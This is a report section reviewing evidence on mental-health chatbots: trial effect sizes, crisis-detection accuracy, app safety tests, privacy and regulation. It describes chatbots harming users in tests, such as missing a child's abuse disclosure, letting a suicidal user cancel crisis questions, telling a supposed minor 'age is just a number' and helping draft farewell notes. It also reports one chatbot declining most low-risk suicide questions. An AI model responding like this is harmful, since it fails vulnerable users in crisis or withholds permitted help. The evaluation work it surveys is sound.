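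The drop from 0.55 to 0.32 exaggerates how quickly the benefit fades. The reviewers assumed a lower correlation, 0.73, between starting and follow-up scores, which widens the estimated spread of changes. On the same assumptions as before, 0.32 corresponds to about 1.3 PHQ-9 points, compared with 1.7 at the end of treatment. The nine trials were also not a random sample of the 27. To see how much people relapsed, the reviewers would need to compare both measurements within those nine trials.

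An earlier review of 32 studies, which Tieu and colleagues summarise, found no statistically significant long-term effects. That finding and the newer figures leave open whether chatbots produce a lasting improvement or mainly help people through a difficult month or two.

It is also unclear whether using a chatbot for longer helps more. Du and colleagues suggest that four to eight weeks may be a critical period, because the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression was 0.38 in trials of that length and only 0.04 in shorter ones. But the effect was 0.44 in trials of eight weeks or more, which gives no reason to stop at eight weeks, and a separate analysis found no significant relationship between the number of days and the result.

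### Who takes part, and who leaves

Half of the 26 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review included students. Students are easy for university researchers to recruit, but they may benefit more from a chatbot than other people would because they are used to typing to strangers. Yuan and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.58 in younger adults and 0.17 in middle-aged ones. In Hang and colleagues' analysis, the effect fell by about 0.2 for every ten-year increase in participants' average age.

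Neither Gong and colleagues nor Du and colleagues found such a relationship, so age remains only a possible explanation. The reviewers also disagree about how to classify participants. Yuan and colleagues class the women in the postpartum Woebot trial as clinical, while Hang and colleagues class them as nonclinical. Each category has only a few trials, so one such decision can change a subgroup's result.

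Attrition averaged 22% in Gong and colleagues' review, and 16 of the 29 trials analysed only the people who finished. Suppose that those who finish gain 1.4 PHQ-9 points from the chatbot and the 22% who leave gain nothing. The average benefit across everyone who started is then:

0.78 × 1.4 ≈ 1.1 points

The bias could be larger if people leave because they are getting worse, or smaller if some leave because they have recovered. To find out, researchers need to follow up people who stop using the chatbot.

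Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for depression as low, both after treatment and at follow-up, partly because participants usually knew which group they were in. For anxiety, they rated it low after treatment and very low at follow-up.

Surprisingly, the better-conducted trials had larger effects in two of the reviews. Hang and colleagues conclude that the existing literature may underestimate how well chatbots work. This is possible, but only one of the 15 trials they reviewed met all six quality criteria, and eight met fewer than three. The criteria cover things like random assignment and missing data, so a trial can meet them and still compare a chatbot with an alternative that isn't expected to work.

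### Company involvement and harms

Company employees helped to run or write up many of the trials of Woebot, Tess and Wysa. A company has an interest in a good result and can influence which comparison group a trial uses, how long it lasts and whether anyone publishes it. The reviews do not show how much this matters. Gong and colleagues tested whether results varied with country, platform, chatbot type and several other features, but neither they nor Hang and colleagues tested whether results varied with who paid for the trial.

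Some of the reviewers have industry connections themselves. Du and colleagues' paper lists Beijing Yuxin Technology among its affiliations, and Hang and colleagues' lists Lingxin AI. That does not make their calculations wrong, and neither review is especially favourable to chatbots. But sponsorship would be easy to add to the next meta-analysis, since most papers declare it.

Gong and colleagues set out to measure symptoms, use and satisfaction, and did not pool harmful events, which is a more serious omission. Symptoms could improve on average even if a few people became much worse. Even careful recording would leave the rate of rare harms uncertain. If about half of the 5,686 participants used a chatbot and none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 950, or roughly 100 people among 100,000 users.

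### Where the 16% figure comes from

A systematic review of 160 chatbot studies published between 2020 and 2024 sorted them into three stages. Bench tests check the software's replies without treating anyone, pilot studies test whether people will use the chatbot, and efficacy studies measure whether users' symptoms improve. Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, only 16% tested clinical efficacy, and 77% were still in early validation. Across all types of chatbot, 47% of the studies focused on efficacy.

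The 16% is therefore a share of published studies. It does not measure the share of chatbots that work, or the share of downloadable products that have been through a trial. Several studies can cover the same chatbot, and many products have not been studied at all. The count ended before Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot trial in 2025.

Other reviewers get different percentages because they count different things. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (2025) found that 4 of 55 papers on language models in mental-health care, or 7%, assessed effects on treatment. Excluding the 14 reviews, opinion pieces and similar papers raises the share to 4 of 41, or about 10%. Only two of the four studies included patients with a diagnosis.

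*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used written cases or simulations, 22 used existing records, and only seven collected new data as people used the models. The review excluded specially trained chatbots such as Therabot, and most of the studies it included concerned tasks such as diagnosis, so its figures are little help in estimating how many therapy chatbots have been through trials.

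The number of trials is more informative than any of these percentages. Zhang and colleagues had found 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots by March 2025, although several had nothing to do with therapy. A percentage can fall while the evidence improves, because bench tests are much quicker to run than trials. If 16 of 100 studies have tested efficacy and researchers then publish five more trials and 95 bench tests, the share drops to 10.5%, even though the number of efficacy studies has risen to 21.

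## Safety, privacy and legal authorisation across the cases

Chatbot trials include few real emergencies, so most evidence on how chatbots handle a crisis comes from researchers who pose as users or test the software on real messages.

### How software finds a crisis message

The simplest way to detect a crisis is to search a user's messages for words such as "suicide". This can flag someone discussing a film about suicide and miss someone who says they hope not to wake up tomorrow. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, published in 2023, found that some app chatbots picked up a few such keywords, while others relied on users to say they were in crisis.

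A classifier estimates the probability of a crisis from the whole message, and the developer chooses the probability at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more crises but also raises more false alarms, which take up staff time and may put off users who only wanted to talk.

Cerebral, a US telehealth company, combined keywords, a classifier and human review to find messages from patients in crisis. Its patients were writing to their clinicians, not to a chatbot, but the software also had to recognise a crisis from text. In October 2022, a keyword filter passed 9,795 of 102,471 messages to the classifier, which flagged any message with at least a 1% probability of being a crisis (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023, *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*). Crisis staff read every flagged message, and about two-thirds of the flags were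 genuine. Staff typically got to a message within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system was introduced.

The paper reports a sensitivity of 97.5% for the system, but it gives two different counts of the crises that the keyword filter discarded. The failure analysis lists four, including a message with the phrase "tired of being alive", while the table of messages shows 28. If 28 is right, the system caught about 93% of crises.

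Test results can also make false alarms look rarer than they will be in practice. The developers of a health chatbot described in *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* tested its crisis detector on 178 messages, of which 104 were crises. It caught 83% of the crises, and 98% of its alarms were genuine. At Cerebral, only about 0.5% of messages were crises. If the same detector read 100,000 messages with that share of crises, and made errors at the same rates, the result would be:

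Crises flagged: 500 × 0.83 = 415

False alarms: 99,500 × 2/74 ≈ 2,690

Share of alarms that are genuine: 415 / (415 + 2,690) ≈ 13%

Everyday messages may be easier to classify than test messages, as Swaminathan and colleagues found, so the real share could be higher. But a clinic that planned around the 98% figure would have far too few staff.

Newer systems use a language model to read the whole conversation. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), a company study of the wellness chatbot Sona, tested one such system on conversations that clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 with no sign of risk. These figures exclude borderline conversations, which are the hardest to judge. In the app, the model reads a conversation only after it has ended.

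Reaching users at risk was much harder than detecting the risk. Among 650 Sona users with at least mild symptoms, 172 triggered an alert within a month, mostly through the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians usually started calling within minutes but reached only 73 of the 172. One user triggered an alert at the start of the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the same user triggered another alert, answered a text and described concrete plans for suicide, and the clinician arranged a welfare check.

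Context can help a language model detect risks that a classifier misses. In the audit of 20,000 conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash, one user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the separate classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports three failures to offer such resources in the first 10,000 conversations and none in the second 10,000. The improvement is less certain because the team tightened its screening rule between the two samples. A language model had to flag a conversation in at least one of four readings in the first sample but at least three in the second, so clinicians had fewer doubtful conversations to check.

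### Tests of apps, from 2018 to 2026

In December 2018 the BBC reporter Geoff White wrote to Woebot posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that this showed "how much you care about connection". *2.3.1 Safety*, a case study on the researcher Piers Gooding's website, reports that neither Woebot nor Wysa told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. Both also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

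England's Children's Commissioner concluded that Woebot and Wysa were not fit for use by children. An NHS trust in London, which was recommending Wysa for children's mental health at the time, promised further testing. Woebot's maker updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. Wysa's maker also promised an update but kept promoting the app to teenagers, arguing that a misclassified message would not increase the risk of self-harm. This defence was weak because a child who has just disclosed abuse needs more than a reply that does not encourage self-harm.

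Seven years later, researchers in Poland tested 29 chatbot apps with messages that escalated from low mood to an immediate plan for suicide. Twenty-four were meant for mental health and five were general-purpose, according to Scienceline. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that none responded adequately, with just over half marginal and the rest inadequate. Most gave US emergency numbers, and only just over half gave the right one even after the researchers entered their location. Developers could easily fix the numbers, but teaching an app to recognise rising risk is harder.

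Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, did especially badly in a test with fictional teenagers. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 consumer chatbots on cases of suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Paediatricians rated 83% of the conversations with general assistants as appropriate, and 22% of those with companions. The general assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and the companions did so in 11%.

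The harshest recent findings concern Wysa. Common Sense Media, a US charity that rates technology for children, tested five mental-health apps with Stanford psychiatrists between January and April 2026. Its report, *AI Mental Health Apps*, rates the risk of Wysa's public app to teenagers as "unacceptable". When a tester wrote something suicidal, the app offered several options, including "You misunderstood". Choosing that option ended the crisis questions, and the conversation moved on. Another tester described vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, a known sign of bulimia. Wysa first asked about feelings, and started its crisis procedure only after the tester named a laxative, which suggests it still relied partly on keywords.

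The app also told a tester posing as a minor in love that "age is just a number", and lost a safety plan a tester had made earlier that day. Wysa's terms allow users aged 13 and over, but the app does not ask their age.

The testers were looking for failures and gave examples rather than rates, so their report cannot show how often Wysa makes such mistakes. It also does not cover the company's NHS referral assistant or its separate product for children. Even so, eight years after the BBC's test, the app should recognise a teenager with obvious signs of an eating disorder.

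Two school services, Sonar and Alongside, did much better. When testers simulated a crisis, a staff member phoned the supposed pupil's guardian within 15 minutes. At Sonar, human coaches send every message and AI only suggests replies, so the service is hardly a chatbot. Alongside does use a chatbot, and it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A school counsellor relying on that label could have missed the disclosure.

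### After the helpline number

Most tests check whether a chatbot recommends outside help, but someone in crisis may refuse it. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how 17 general-purpose chatbots respond to such refusals (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject.

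In all 2,550 conversations, the chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a model, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

How often a model repeats its recommendation to seek outside help is a poor measure of good care on its own. The four Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety once the subject had changed. A counsellor would probably want to know why the person was refusing, yet only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping them. Nobody has tested which approach makes people more likely to accept help. The researchers tested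 the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add.

Transluce, a US non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. Most recent models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes a model recommended support and wrote the note in the same reply.

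Chatbots still have difficulty with indirect signs of risk. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 crisis messages and found that all handled ambiguous signals poorly, although two gave very few harmful replies. In a separate audit of nine chatbots, reported by Becker's Behavioral Health in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, the most concerning behaviour came in conversations with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes research in which chatbots sometimes offered crisis resources to people at low risk but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

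### How often users come to harm

These tests show what chatbots can do wrong, but not how many people they harm, because a user may follow a bad reply, ignore it or close the app. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, August 2026) found 119 articles on the subject. Of the 29 that dealt with using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. The review concludes that the frequency of most harms is unclear.

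It is also hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use worsens mental health or poor mental health leads to heavier use. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The evidence on delusions is even more limited, since six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" were theoretical.

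Trials could supply better figures on harm, but researchers often do not look for it systematically. Of the 37 studies of digital self-help for young people in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, so when a trial reports no harm, the researchers may not have checked for it.

### Who protects the conversation

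In the United States, the law that protects a conversation depends mainly on who runs the chatbot. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patients' data for them. It protects a new mother's texts to a hospital's chatbot, but usually not the same words typed into an app she downloaded herself. Diel and colleagues note that this lack of protection extends even to chatbots marketed for mental-health support.

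| Who runs the chatbot | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or clinic | HIPAA, which also binds the software supplier | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and medical confidentiality |
| A company selling directly to the public | Consumer-protection law and some state privacy laws | GDPR |

The GDPR, which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, gives health information extra protection whether a hospital or an app company holds it. A company needs a specific legal ground to use this information, often the user's explicit consent. Users can also ask a company to delete their data, with some exceptions.

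The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against a consumer app company that breaks its privacy promises, and its breach rule requires many health apps to notify users if the app discloses their data without permission. But these rules leave more to the company's own privacy policy than HIPAA does.

Health-care providers can also handle patient data badly. Cerebral, whose crisis detector worked well, had passed information about more than three million people to advertising and technology companies through tracking tools on its website and apps. In 2024 it agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle an FTC case that also covered its cancellation practices.

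### When a company closes or changes hands

A company that shuts down can delete users' conversations, keep them in anonymised form or sell them. Woebot Health gave its users about two months to download their conversations. Earkick and Youper, which together reported more than three million users, disappeared from app stores without warning or public explanation during Common Sense Media's tests in April 2026. People who relied on the two apps lost that support and were not referred to another service.

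If a company is sold, its privacy policy may allow the data to go to the buyer. If the policy forbids such a transfer, US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company sell the data only if the sale fits the policy, or if a court approves it after appointing an ombudsman to examine the effect on privacy. By contrast, HIPAA still covers patient records when a hospital or clinic is sold to another health-care provider.

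People told the characters on Character.AI, a companion service outside health care, things they might have told a therapist, but they did not have a patient's legal protections. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported the following month. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval. It said adults' data would move with the service, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

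### Wellness product or medical device

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and the careful wording of Wysa's public app reflects this. An app that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating an illness is not a device. The same breathing exercise can therefore be a wellness product if the company offers it for everyday stress, but a medical device if the company claims it treats an anxiety disorder.

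A company that wants to make a medical claim can usually either show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, as UpDoc did, or ask the FDA to assess it as a new type of device, which generally requires more evidence. There is no authorised therapy chatbot to compare with, so the first company to seek permission for one will probably need the second route.

The FDA grants breakthrough designation when a device has a reasonable chance of treating a serious condition more effectively than existing options. The designation lets the company discuss its trial plans with FDA reviewers earlier and more often, and gives its application priority. The company must still provide evidence that the device works.

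On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require for a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, that treats adults with major depression. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a law firm's account, summarises the advice:

- Trials should use established measures of depression, exclude as few people as possible and count suicidal thoughts and self-injury as safety events.
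- Developers should report how often the software misses such events, and start with clinicians supervising the chatbot before giving it more independence.
- After launch, companies should monitor use, outcomes and changes in the model's behaviour, and both patients and clinicians should be able to report harm.

The advice does not bind the FDA, but it sets a higher standard than existing trials have met. The Virginia trial of Woebot excluded adolescents with recent suicidal plans, and Therabot's researchers also excluded some people at high risk. These exclusions were reasonable precautions in early research, but because of them the trials provide little evidence about the patients who worried the committee most.

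On 20 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* reporting that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care. It adds that two companies had advertised a designation for faster review, a description that fits Woebot Health and Wysa. The FDA has authorised other mental-health software, including apps that deliver CBT through fixed lessons.

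### The UK and EU routes

British and European regulators also start from the maker's stated purpose. For chatbots, they differ mainly in how much software the lowest risk class can include.

| | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, based on older EU law | Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021 |
| Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | Can be Class I, unless it allows direct diagnosis | Class IIa or higher |
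| Who checks a Class I device before sale | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who checks a Class IIa device before sale | An approved outside body | An approved outside body |

Wysa certified its own referral assistant in Britain, but the assistant would probably need an outside assessment in the EU if clinicians used its questionnaire scores in their decisions. An outside assessment costs more than self-certification, which may matter to a small developer or a university team such as ChatPal's.

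A device mark in either system does not mean that a chatbot has outperformed a comparison group in a randomised trial. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence, but how much they need depends on the product and what they claim it does. Health services therefore often ask for more evidence before they pay. NICE's conditional recommendation of the two referral assistants requires further studies, and under Germany's Digital Healthcare Act, companies must submit evidence of safety and benefit before public insurers reimburse an app.

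The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the chatbot has a medical purpose. AI systems that need an outside assessment as medical devices also count as high-risk under the Act and must meet further requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight.

### State laws and the case for a ban

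Several US states acted before the FDA did. Their laws differ in whether they regulate the service, the advertising or the chatbot's behaviour.

| State law | Main rule for chatbots | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' identifiable health information | $2,500 |
| Nevada, AB 406 (July 2025) | Companies may not offer or advertise AI as able to provide professional mental-health care | $15,000 |
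| Illinois, HB 1806 (August 2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it | $10,000 |

Illinois still lets therapists use AI for administration and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing session recordings. It also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a wellness app may be legal there if its developer does not present it as therapy. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that some app developers had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer.

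California regulates how chatbots behave, and since January 2026 it has required companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Another Californian law prohibits names or branding that imply an AI system is a licensed therapist. New York's rules for companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, include a duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

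The argument for banning AI therapy is mainly about accountability. A therapist who misses a suicidal crisis can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim, and colleagues may notice the mistake. Common Sense Media argues that an app company faces none of these checks, although AI companies have been sued. Since nobody knows how often chatbots cause harm, a state may reasonably want evidence that AI therapy is safe before it lets companies sell it, as it would with a drug.

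Opponents of a ban on therapy products answer that many people cannot get a therapist, and that the trials found a small average benefit for depression. A ban may also send users to general-purpose chatbots. In Slingshot's own tests, Ash gave harmful replies to 8.4% of prompts about eating disorders, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2. Ash also answered far fewer harmless questions directly, including only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions about suicide, all of which GPT-5.2 answered.

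Common Sense Media's results for Wysa show that an app built for mental health can also be unsafe, so whether a chatbot was built for that purpose is not a reliable guide to its safety. Regulating how chatbots behave seems more promising than regulating them by category, provided the rules cover enough of the conversation. All 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study would have met a simple duty to refer a suicidal user to help, including those that dropped the subject after one refusal.

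### The users whom product rules miss

Many people seek emotional support from chatbots that were not designed to provide it. Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used a language model for mental-health purposes. In another survey, 49% of people with self-reported mental-health problems had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for support. GAO reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025.

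ChatGPT probably has more users in crisis than all the chatbots in clinical trials combined. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Medical device law mostly does not cover these conversations, because OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a treatment for depression. Nevada's and Illinois's laws are also aimed mainly at services that offer or claim to offer therapy.

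A rule covering every conversation about mental health would need to define which conversations count. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* applied two definitions to the same 620,699 conversations. The narrow definition, which required the user to ask explicitly for help, included 1,317 conversations (0.21%), while the broad one included 30,394 (4.9%). The narrow definition would be easier for companies to apply, but it could leave out users who hint at their distress without asking for help, whose risk chatbots are most likely to miss.
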